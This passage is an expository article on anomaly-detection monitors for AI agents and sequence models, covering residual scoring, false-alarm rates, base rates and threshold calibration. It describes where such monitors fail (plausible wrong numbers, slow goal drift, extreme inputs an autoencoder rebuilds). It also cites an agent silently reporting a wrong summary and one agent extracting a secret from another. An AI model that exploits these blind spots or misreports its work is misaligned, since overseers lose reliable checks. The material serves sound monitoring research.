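# Anomaly Detection on the Outputs of Learned Sequence Models, and Its False-Alarm Rates

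## What these monitors watch, and what counts as a false alarm

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the pattern of the rest. Engineers use it on turbines, payment networks and computer logs, mostly because they have long records of normal operation and few of breakdowns. Researchers now apply it to learned sequence models, which are programs trained on data to produce or predict an ordered stream. A language model, a familiar example, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its stream consists of steps such as a message, a file read or a database query.

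The monitor is a separate program, usually much smaller than the model it monitors. It learns a baseline from recordings of healthy behaviour, measures at each new step how far the model has departed from that baseline, and raises an alarm when the departure is too large. It doesn't need examples of failures. But an alarm only means that the behaviour is unusual, and much of what a healthy agent does is unusual. Whether the monitor is practical therefore depends on its false-alarm rate, which for the same monitor can be 1% of steps or 70% of whole runs.

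### One episode, from telemetry to alarm

Suppose a company has an agent check a month of supplier invoices against its ledger. One complete run, from task to final answer, is called an episode, and this one takes 120 steps. At step 83 the file server returns an empty folder. The agent reports no error, treats the missing invoices as paid, hurries through the rest of the month and ends with a fluent but wrong summary. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calls this a silent failure, meaning that the agent misses its goal but raises no exception, returns no error code and shows no latency spike.

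The monitor has to work from telemetry, the quantities the system records at each step. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework for groups of cooperating agents, logs every language model call and tool use, and extracts measurements such as token counts, durations and the number of tools used. It also converts the text of each model output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. An operator with access to the model's weights can also record activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes.

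At each step $t$ the monitor's own model produces an expected value $\hat{x}_t$ for the telemetry $x_t$, either by predicting it from earlier steps or by compressing the observed values and reconstructing them. The residual is the difference, $x_t - \hat{x}_t$. Take step 91 of the invoice episode, with invented figures. The monitor expected 180 tokens of output and observed 60. It expected a response in 2 seconds and observed 1, and it expected 6 tool calls over the last ten steps and observed 2. To put these on one scale it divides each residual by its usual size on healthy data (say 40 tokens, half a second and 2 calls), which gives −3, −2 and −2. The anomaly score condenses them into a single number, here the root mean square:

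$$s_{91} = \sqrt{\frac{(-3)^2 + (-2)^2 + (-2)^2}{3}} \approx 2.4$$

On healthy steps this score sits around 1. If the operator has put the threshold at 2, step 91 raises the alarm.

Naagarajan and Streif use a score of this form, with between 3,584 and 8,192 activation values per step instead of three numbers. Their expected value is cruder because it is always the average over successful runs. Solomon and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then approximately reconstructs the input from that code. They treat a high reconstruction error as the sign of an anomaly.

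### Why not train on failures, or ask another model?

Few operators have the thousands of labelled failures that would let them train an ordinary classifier, because a silent failure goes unnoticed until somebody checks the outcome. Labels for single steps are even scarcer. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), whose *E-valuator* method adds statistical guarantees to the scores of models that check an agent's work, point out that improving such a checker by further training requires a correctness label for every action in every run. Successful runs are easier to collect, because operators can often recognise them afterwards by their results, such as a ledger that balances. Naagarajan and Streif fit their whole detector, including its threshold, to successful runs.

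The other option is to have a second language model read and judge every step. This requires at least one more model call per step, and Solomon and colleagues object to the delay and the computing cost. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a related design, the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen model outputs for policy violations in real time. These added 23% to computing cost. Anthropic then ran a light check on all traffic and used the expensive analysis only on the small share it flagged, which cut the overhead to about 1%. A residual-based monitor is an obvious candidate for the light check.

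Computer security faced the same choice decades ago. Axelsson's 2000 article on systems that look for break-ins in computer logs, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts anomaly detection with signature detection, which works from a list of known bad behaviour. Signature detection misses anything that isn't on the list. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless behaviour that is new.

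### The error rates

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that trigger an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real failures that do; machine-learning papers call it recall. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, so either rate means little without the other. (A monitor that always sounds has a perfect detection rate.)

Detection delay is the number of steps between the onset of the failure and the alarm, which is 8 in the invoice episode. This definition applies only to failures that have an onset, and many do not. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs from a customer-service benchmark, looking for the step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal, and could verify such a step in only 66. In most of the failures, the agent had given up while the goal was still within reach. Measuring a delay for those runs requires a convention for when giving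 up began.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, so it is low whenever either is low.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the threshold out altogether. Draw one failure and one healthy case at random; AUROC is the probability that the failure has the higher score $S$, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

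$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ belongs to the failure and $S^-$ to the healthy case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It is handy for comparing scores, but an operator has to run the monitor at one particular threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors fell on safe runs. It calls this a high false-positive rate, but by the definitions above it is one minus precision. The false-alarm rate divides the number of false alarms by the number of healthy cases, not by the number of alarms, and the two measures differ greatly when failures are rare.

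### When failures are rare

Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes a day and 10 of them fail. Its monitor detects 80% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate on healthy episodes. Each day it catches 8 failures and raises about 500 false alarms on the 9,990 healthy episodes. Only 8 of the roughly 508 alarms are real, so precision is about 1.6% and F1 is about 3%.

The general formula, as Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply it to agent monitors, is

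$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

with $\pi$ the share of episodes that fail, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. A better detection rate barely helps here: catching all 10 failures lifts precision only to 2%. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.5%, lifts it to 14%. For half of the alarms to be real the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per episode.

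Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The share of intrusive records is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, only 58% of alarms are real. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds under quite different assumptions because normal records so heavily outnumber intrusive ones.

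The precision that operators require is less certain. In the 2000 article, Axelsson could find no experiments on this from computer security and relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how the precision of detectors for AI agents depends on how common attacks are. One of their detectors, trained on synthetic agent runs, reached an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the failure rate in the invoice example, its precision is 0.004. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. The company's monitor in the invoice example would have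 a precision of 94% on a test set that is half failures.

The monitor is still useful for choosing which episodes to review. A reviewer who reads the 508 episodes it flags in a day finds 8 of that day's 10 failures, whereas 508 episodes drawn at random each day would contain about one failure every two days. Naagarajan and Streif, whose monitor also had low precision, conclude that it should rank runs for human review, not replace that review. This works if reviews are quick, but not if every alarm halts an agent or wakes an engineer.

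### Per step or per episode

The 5% in that calculation was a rate per episode. A monitor that scores every step, however, has 120 chances to go wrong in a healthy invoice episode. If each step has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the steps are independent, meaning that the score at one step carries no information about the score at another, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

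At 1% per step and 120 steps this is $1 - 0.99^{120}$, or 70%. To hold the rate for the whole episode to 1%, the operator has to solve the formula backwards and gets 0.0084% per step, about one healthy step in 12,000. (Control engineers would quote the average run length, the mean number of healthy steps before a false alarm.)

| False-alarm rate per step | Episode of 10 steps | 20 steps | 120 steps |
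|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 70.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.0084% | 0.08% | 0.17% | 1.0% |

The two calculations compound. For half of all alarms to be real, the company needs a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per episode, or about one false alarm in 150,000 healthy steps. This is close to Axelsson's figure for log records.

Real steps are seldom independent, but Gao gives limits that hold under any form of dependence. The rate per episode is at least $p$ and at most the smaller of $np$ and 1. At 1% per step and 120 steps, it could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the rate per step alone hardly constrains it. With the upper limit, however, an operator can keep the rate per episode at or below 1% by setting the rate per step to 1% divided by 120. The resulting threshold may be higher than necessary, though, and so miss more failures.

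Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured per-call and per-episode false-alarm rates on the same episodes. One agent pressed another, over as many as 20 rounds, to give away a secret such as a deploy token, and a detector read the target's activations before each model call. The detector was a classifier trained on labelled leaks rather than a residual-based monitor, but the same arithmetic applies. Its threshold was set so that 5% of benign calls exceeded it. Episodes in which the target never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If alarms were independent, about 69% of episodes of that length would contain at least one, but the observed share was 59%. Raghav attributes the gap to alarms clustering in the same episodes. Some of it may also come from variation in episode length, because the predicted share rises more slowly as $n$ grows, so short episodes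 lower the average more than long ones raise it.

When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one benign episode in twenty contained an alarm, the share of leaking calls that the detector caught fell from 82% to 21%. Even this result is probably optimistic, because Raghav set the stricter threshold using the test episodes themselves.

The right unit depends on what an alarm sets in motion. If it sends one step to a reviewer, the rate per step gives the workload: at 1%, an average of 1.2 false alarms in each healthy invoice episode, whatever the dependence. If it stops the agent, only the first alarm matters, and the operator needs the rate per episode. Sadhuka and colleagues define their false-alarm rate in this second way, as the probability that the score of a successful run ever crosses the threshold $h$:

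$$\Pr(\text{there is a step } t \le T \text{ with } s_t > h) \le \alpha$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run, which nobody knows in advance, and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. Success means a correct final output, so an alarm at step 50 of the invoice episode counts as a detection, even though nothing had gone wrong yet.

### Independence, stationarity, exchangeability

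The conversion formula leaned on independence, and most guarantees for monitors lean on that or on one of two related properties.

An agent's steps depend on one another because everything the model has written so far is part of its next input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an effect called self-conditioning, in which a model whose context contains its own past errors goes on to make more of them. Limiting the context to the most recent turns improved the performance of one model, Gemma3 12B, on long tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews that finding, adds that the effect disappears in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers. Even then, steps can depend on one another in other ways. For example, a slow server is slow for many steps in a row.

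Stationarity means the distribution of the data does not change over time. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is roughly stationary over a year, while the temperature outside is not. The outputs of a deployed language model stop being stationary when its developer ships an update, when its users change, or when someone replaces the documents it retrieves. Their distribution can also change within one episode. The invoice agent mostly reads at the start and mostly writes at the end, so an output length that is typical at step 110 would be odd at step 5.

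Data are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since drawing an ace makes another ace less likely. The temperature of the room with the thermostat is stationary but not exchangeable, because it drifts smoothly from minute to minute and a shuffled record would jump about. An agent's steps are not exchangeable either, because it opens a file before editing it. Nor are conversations when a user who got a poor answer rephrases the question.

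The method of Sadhuka and colleagues requires only that episodes be independent draws from one distribution, and it allows any dependence between the scores within an episode. Whole episodes meet this condition more easily than individual steps do, at least if each episode starts with no memory of the last. Updating the model between calibration and use would still break the condition.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, builds a general position on these failures. Statisticians, on this view, should treat the deployment of a language model as a problem of statistical process control, the factory discipline of plotting a measurement from a production line and stepping in when it leaves the range of ordinary variation. The unit of analysis becomes the whole history of prompts, responses and feedback. From each completed interaction the operator computes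 a score $Z_t$, for reliability, safety or whatever is at stake, and the alarm comes at the first moment when a statistic of the scores so far exceeds a limit:

$$\tau = \min\{t : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\}$$

The operator picks $b$ to control false alarms under a reference regime, then wants the shortest possible detection delay. The monitor now tests whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good.

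Xie prefers to build the score from the observable record, with activations as an optional refinement, because operators often have no access to a model's internals. The article is an invited discussion piece and reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that its framework works on real agents. Xie also points out that an alarm may mean the system has entered a new regime, in which case the old calibration, including the false-alarm rate the operator relied on, may no longer hold until someone rebuilds it on new data.

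## How a model of normal behaviour produces residuals

The monitor's prediction of 180 tokens at step 91 of the invoice episode came from a model of healthy behaviour. The simplest such model is an average over healthy runs, which does not account for what the agent has just done. That context matters because the 60 tokens observed are short for a summary but normal for a message that accompanies a file read. Forecasters, which predict the next step from earlier ones, and autoencoders, which reconstruct a whole stretch of telemetry, do account for it. Engineers fit both to healthy data alone and rely on them to perform poorly on any other data, which they often but not always do.

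### Forecasting the next step

A forecaster has to carry information forward from earlier steps. A recurrent network does this with a state, a list of numbers $h_t$ that it recomputes at every step from the previous state and the new telemetry $x_t$. The forecast is a weighted sum of the entries in the state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A h_t + a$$

The function tanh maps each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $W$, $U$, $A$ and the offsets $b$, $a$ until the forecasts on healthy runs are as close as possible to what followed. Information from step 5 that could help predict step 91 has to persist through 85 updates of the state. The corrections that training passes back through those updates usually fade, so a plain recurrent network rarely learns patterns that span so many steps.

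The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second list, the cell state $c_t$, which changes only as much as a set of gates allows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $g_t$ is new content computed from the latest telemetry and the previous $h$. The network computes the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ from the same inputs, and their entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old content to keep, $i_t$ how much new content to add, and $o_t$ how much to pass on. An entry whose forget gate stays at 0.5 loses 99.9% of its content after ten steps. At 0.99, it still has 37% after a hundred steps. An entry that fades this slowly could store, for instance, whether the invoice agent has moved on from reading to writing.

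Malhotra, Vig and colleagues (2015), in *Long Short Term Memory Networks for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, built a detector on this network. It forecasts several steps ahead, so each observation has several predictions to answer to. With a horizon of three, step 91 has forecasts from steps 88, 89 and 90, and therefore three errors for every quantity. The detector puts these errors into one vector and compares it with the errors on healthy data that the network had not trained on. (Errors on the training data would be misleadingly small.)

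The LSTM outscored a plain recurrent network on two datasets with patterns spanning many steps, as measured by a variant of F1 that weights precision far above recall. It scored 0.84 against 0.71 on recordings of a space shuttle valve, and 0.90 against 0.69 on a building's power demand. On engine data without such patterns, the LSTM scored 0.89 and the plain network 0.90. The LSTM's recall was only 0.10 to 0.17, because every unflagged point in an anomalous stretch counted as a miss, even if it looked normal.

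Event types in a computer log can't be subtracted from one another, so logs need another kind of residual. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a log as a language whose words are the print statements in a program's source code. Its LSTM takes the most recent entries as input and gives a probability for every possible next entry. An entry is an anomaly if it is not among the $g$ most probable. Suppose the invoice agent, after opening a folder, reads a file 80% of the time, opens a subfolder 15% and runs a search 4%. With $g = 3$, sending an e-mail would raise an alarm. But the rule uses only rank, so if the agent read a file 99.99% of the time, the third-ranked action would still pass despite being very improbable.

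An ordinary event can also carry unusual values, as when the folder listing at step 83 of the invoice episode returns zero files. To detect such cases, Du and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each event type. Each LSTM predicts the numbers in the next entry of its type, including the time since the previous entry, and the mean squared error of that prediction is the residual.

In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory trained a separate small LSTM to forecast each telemetry channel. They did this partly because LSTMs are poor at predicting many outputs at once, and partly because an alarm then points to a particular channel. They smoothed the absolute errors over time because abrupt changes in value cause spikes in error even on a healthy channel. The average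 prediction error was 5.5% for a satellite with routine operations and 6.8% for the Curiosity rover, which does more varied work, and detection was also worse on the rover. A general-purpose agent is probably more like the rover than the satellite.

Some prediction errors come from events outside the system. When a driver presses the accelerator, torque jumps in a way that past torque could not have predicted. Malhotra and colleagues had their network forecast the accelerator as well as the torque. The network gets both wrong at the same moment, but healthy data contain many such paired errors, so they do not count as unusual. Hundman and colleagues instead gave their network the commands sent to the spacecraft as an extra input. For an agent, a new user message is like the press of the accelerator, and either method could apply.

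Later work has mostly changed the network and kept the idea. *ContraLog* (2026), a successor to DeepLog, uses masked language modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a sequence from what surrounds them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, forecasts the telemetry of language-model agents with an echo-state network, which is a recurrent network that leaves most of its weights untrained:

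$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A\,[h_t;\, x_t;\, 1]$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ are random and stay fixed, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the state changes. The state is a scrambled record of recent inputs, and training only has to find the matrix $A$ that turns it into a forecast. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Fitting took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds to train all the weights of a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The speed matters if every deployment needs its own baseline, as Dubey found.

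### Compressing and rebuilding

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $E$ turns the input $x$ into a code, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Training minimises the squared difference between the two over the healthy set:

$$\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{healthy}} \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

If the code has fewer numbers than the input, the network cannot copy the input and has to exploit regularities in it. For example, when latency rises in step with output length, one number is enough to reconstruct both. If an input breaks that regularity, the network reconstructs it inaccurately, and the residual is the difference between the input and its reconstruction.

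*LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) extended this to sequences. One LSTM processes a window of telemetry from start to end, and its final state is the code. A second LSTM starts from that state and rebuilds the window from the last step to the first. During training, it receives the true value of the step it has just rebuilt. In use, it receives its own output instead, so an error at one step can carry over to the next.

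The autoencoder was motivated by machinery such as earth diggers, whose sensor readings depend on what the operator does and are hard to predict even one step ahead. On an engine of that kind, the LSTM forecaster had a precision of 0.03 and a recall of 0.07, while the autoencoder reached 0.96 and 0.18. The autoencoder doesn't have to predict the operator's actions, because the window it compresses already reflects them. The forecaster did better on three more predictable series. In agent telemetry, the next tool call is often easy to predict, but the next user message seldom is.

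A forecaster produces a residual as soon as a step is over, but an autoencoder has to wait for a full window. Engineers shorten this delay by overlapping the windows, as *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) does. The paper's design differs little from the one of ten years earlier.

Solomon and colleagues use three autoencoders for groups of agents. One LSTM autoencoder reconstructs measurements such as duration and token count, and another reconstructs embeddings of the text. The third autoencoder, which is linear, reconstructs the joined codes from the first two, so it can flag an unusual combination of text and behaviour even when neither is unusual alone.

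*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reconstructs an agent's whole plan with a GRU autoencoder. Reconstruction error can reveal a malformed plan, but the model also reconstructs a well-formed plan for the wrong task accurately. Advani therefore added a second training objective that pulls a plan's code towards the embedding of its own task and away from those of other tasks, which raised F1 on artificially corrupted plans from 0.75 to 0.92. The code has 128 numbers regardless of plan length. Valid plans of more than ten steps no longer fit well, so their reconstruction error rises and precision drops. A 120-step invoice episode would be a severe test for a code of that size.

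### From many residuals to one score

A monitor that tracks forty quantities produces forty residuals at every step. It scales each residual by its usual size on healthy data, as in the invoice example, and then has to combine them into one number.

Many monitors average the squares. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for faults in engine data, averages squared errors over all sensors and all time steps in a window. The alternative is to take the largest. The choice matters more than it seems to, as a constructed example shows. Let forty scaled residuals be independent and normally distributed on healthy steps, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average square is then about 1. Now one quantity, say the number of tool calls, goes badly wrong and its residual reaches 4. Its square is 16, and if the other 39 squares still average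 1, the score is

$$\frac{39 \times 1 + 16}{40} = 1.375$$

About 1 healthy step in 17 scores that high by chance. But the largest residual is 4, and only 1 healthy step in 400 has a residual that large. When all forty quantities shift by one standard deviation, the largest residual is the less sensitive of the two measures.

| Failure | Average square | Healthy steps that score as high | Largest residual | Healthy steps that score as high |
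|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity at 4, the rest normal | 1.375 | 1 in 17 | 4 | 1 in 400 |
| All forty shifted by 1 | about 2 | 1 in 5,400 | typically 3.1 | 1 in 14 |

The same dilution happens over time. If the score also averages over a window of 30 steps, a single residual of 4 is one value among 1,200 and raises the average by about 0.01. Advani first tried averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and found that the good steps masked the bad ones.

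Dubey's telemetry describes each step with 32 numbers for its text, 4 for the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and 7 for the action, its timing and its errors. Averaging all 43 would hide a shift in the 4 uncertainty numbers. The monitor therefore takes the largest squared residual in each group, accumulates it over time separately for each group, and bases its alarm on the highest total. In simulated telemetry, this scoring accounted for most of the monitor's advantage over the alternatives, and a GRU with the same scoring outperformed the echo-state network, so how a monitor combines residuals can matter more than which network produces them.

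Neither the average nor the maximum considers how residuals move together. Mahalanobis distance does. With $\mu$ the mean of the healthy residual vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and how strongly each pair varies together, the squared distance of a residual vector $e$ is

$$D^2 = (e-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e-\mu)$$

Scaled residuals for output length and latency might have a correlation of 0.9, since longer outputs take more time to generate. A step with residuals (2, 2) is longer and slower than predicted, which is common, while a step with (2, −2) is longer but faster, which is unusual. The sum of squares is 8 for both steps, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second.

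Malhotra and colleagues used this formula in 2016. Their 2015 rule flagged errors with a low density under a fitted normal distribution, which is equivalent because that density falls as $D^2$ rises. *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection* (2019) recommends the formula over the raw reconstruction error for data from cars.

Computing the distance for forty quantities requires estimating 820 separate entries in $\Sigma$, which takes a lot of healthy data. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the sum of squares, and a shift in one quantity is as diluted as before. An operator also cannot use the normal distribution to calculate a false-alarm rate. When Hundman and colleagues tested their smoothed errors for normality, every set failed.

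### Failures that leave small residuals

A monitor of this kind rests on the assumption that failures are hard to predict or rebuild. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this can be false however extreme the input. Their proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions in which healthy data vary most and is equivalent to the simplest autoencoder. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, PCA rebuilds $x$ as $xVV^\top$. Now take any point $a = cV^\top$ made up of those directions alone. Since $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

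$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

The residual is exactly zero. Nothing limits the size of $c$, so $a$ can lie as far from the healthy data as one likes.

If output length and latency rise and fall together in healthy data, the autoencoder can store their average and rebuild both from it. It distorts (2, −2) badly but returns (50, 50) intact, so it could miss an agent stuck producing enormous outputs with latency to match. Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in small non-linear networks whose code was a single number, and in image data. A tighter code, the usual remedy for networks that learn to copy their input, doesn't help here. Bouman and Heskes are also sceptical of checking whether the code itself is unusual, because in their experiments anomalies could have codes close to healthy ones.

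The proof shows that such points exist, but not that real failures often produce them. In the example, a limit on output length would catch (50, 50), which is a good reason to keep simple checks on the raw telemetry alongside the autoencoder.

Forecasters can miss slow change. Suppose the agent's outputs shrink by one token per step, from 180 to 60 over the whole episode. A forecaster that relies mainly on the latest values is wrong by about one token each time, which is too small to notice against a usual error of 40. The final step would be three standard deviations below a fixed average of 180. Dubey found that monitors that score the surprise at each step all missed slow goal drift, in which an agent gradually wanders from its task, but caught most abrupt changes of goal. Dubey's monitor already adds up small deviations, which is the standard way to detect slow change, but this works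 only if the residuals contain those deviations.

Both constructions work less well when the supposedly healthy training data contain failures. The model learns to predict or rebuild the failures, and the estimate of the usual error grows. In the invoice example, if the true healthy error is 40 tokens and 5% of the training steps come from undetected failures with an error of 120, the monitor will estimate the usual error as $\sqrt{0.95 \times 40^2 + 0.05 \times 120^2} \approx 47$. The next failure of that kind will then score 2.5 instead of 3, even if the model has learned nothing from the bad steps.

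*ContraLog* measured the combined effect by adding abnormal sequences to its training logs and treating them as normal. Performance fell moderately with up to 2% contamination and further from 3%, with F1 down to 62% at 5%. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested 14 methods on 57 data sets and found that contamination hurt every detector based on reconstruction or on a related technique, denoising. Without a filter, its own method performed worse than all the classical methods.

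Classical methods seem more robust. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminated training data by up to 10% and found that the ranking of detectors on clean data changed substantially. PCA and three other methods that summarise the data coarsely changed much less than the worst-affected detectors, and neural networks fell in between.

Contaminated training data matters more for agents that fail more often. The company whose agent fails in 10 of 10,000 episodes could train on everything and have 0.1% contamination, well below the level that caused problems for *ContraLog*. If an agent fails at one task in ten, its failures need to be removed before training, and silent failures are the hardest to find. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tries to remove anomalies without labels, by tracking how well an autoencoder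 reconstructs each point early in training and deleting the suspicious ones. Deleting every odd-looking run also removes some that are rare but healthy, and the monitor will then raise false alarms on similar runs later. DeepLog instead adds an example to the model whenever an operator marks an alarm as false, so one wrong verdict can make a real failure part of the baseline.

Errors of content change an agent's telemetry the least. If the agent copies an invoice of 1,450 euros as 1,540, it writes the same number of tokens, makes the same tool calls and takes the same time, and the embedding of its text barely changes. This leaves no residual to find, whatever the network, score or threshold. Dubey reports detection rates of at most 20% when an agent received the wrong document, and regards a wrong but plausible number as undetectable from telemetry. Catching such an error requires an outside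 reference, such as a program that recomputes the total from the files the agent received.

### When sequence memory helps

A memoryless monitor scores each step by itself. The usual version computes the Mahalanobis distance of the raw telemetry from the healthy mean, without a forecast. Naagarajan and Streif use a simpler related method, the average over successful runs. Such monitors need less computation and are easier to fit, so a recurrent network ought to outperform them to be worth using.

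Memory can help a model detect a value that is wrong only in its context. File reads are normal for the invoice agent at step 10 but odd at step 115, when it should be writing its summary. Hundman and colleagues classed 43 of their 105 spacecraft anomalies as contextual, meaning that fixed limits or distances would probably miss them. Their LSTMs detected 69% of these and 90% of the rest. This suggests that memory made it possible to detect about 30 of the 105 anomalies, but the estimate depends on their classification because they ran no memoryless detector for comparison.

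Dubey ran an echo-state monitor and a Mahalanobis monitor on 1,002 agent episodes with failures injected at a known step. The echo-state monitor's detection rate was higher by 9 percentage points when the episode continued for three steps or fewer after the failure began, by 14 points for four to eight steps, and by 40 points for nine or more. On the data sets with the shortest episodes, a memoryless monitor ranked failures better. The comparison doesn't isolate the forecaster's contribution, because the echo-state monitor also accumulates evidence across steps, and a longer episode gives it more to accumulate.

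Many failures end too soon after onset for this. In a public collection of agent runs that Dubey also tested, only 53 of 771 failures had nine or more steps after the onset, and 61% ended within three. For episodes this short, the memoryless Mahalanobis distance is the sensible default. In longer ones, it is still worth running alongside the echo-state forecaster because the two miss different failures. Of the 1,002 injected failures, the echo-state monitor alone caught 273 and the Mahalanobis monitor alone caught 57.

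## Setting a threshold from healthy data

In the invoice example, the operator set the threshold at 2 because healthy scores are around 1. A sounder method is to run the monitor on a calibration set of healthy episodes that were not used to train it, and to choose the threshold from their scores. Scores from training episodes would make the threshold too low. Several rules can turn calibration scores into a threshold, but only some provide a false-alarm rate that an operator can rely on.

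### Standard deviations and quantiles

The most familiar rule adds $k$ standard deviations $s$ to the mean $m$ of the healthy scores:

$$h = m + k s$$

If healthy scores are normally distributed, $k = 3$ gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13% per step. Raising $k$ to 3.76 lowers the rate to 0.0084%, which limits false alarms to 1% of 120-step episodes if steps are independent.

Anomaly scores are rarely normally distributed, because squaring the residuals stretches the upper tail. For instance, the average of two squared normal residuals follows an exponential distribution. With scaled residuals, its mean and standard deviation are both 1, so $k = 3.76$ puts the threshold at 4.76. Then $e^{-4.76}$, or 0.86%, of healthy steps exceed the threshold, about 100 times the intended rate, and 64% of healthy episodes would contain a false alarm. At $k = 3$ the rate is 1.8% instead of 0.13%, a smaller relative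 error, because the ratio between the two tail probabilities grows with $k$. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that the rate is at most $1/(1+k^2)$, which is 10% at $k = 3$.

An empirical quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator sorts the calibration scores and picks the value that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. This works well for a moderate $\alpha$, but at 0.0084% per step the operator needs about 12,000 healthy steps to expect even one score above the threshold. A hundred invoice episodes contain 12,000 steps, but these amount to far fewer independent observations, since one slow server can raise the scores of a whole episode.

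### One score per episode

An operator who cares about the false-alarm rate per episode can calibrate the threshold on whole episodes. The monitor records the highest score in each healthy episode, and the threshold is a quantile of these maxima. An episode triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so if 5% of healthy maxima exceed it, 5% of healthy episodes contain a false alarm, however the steps within an episode depend on one another. Raghav's stricter threshold was of this kind, and about one benign episode in twenty crossed it.

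The drawback is that 100 episodes now supply only 100 numbers for setting the threshold. A long episode also has more chances to produce a high score. If the calibration set mixes lengths, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over that mix, and long episodes will raise false alarms more often than short ones.

### The conformal threshold

Which of the 100 sorted maxima should be the threshold? Conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from ranks, gives an exact answer. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work it out for anomaly detection. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the scores of $n$ healthy episodes and $S_{n+1}$ the score of a new one. The conformal p-value of the new episode is

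$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

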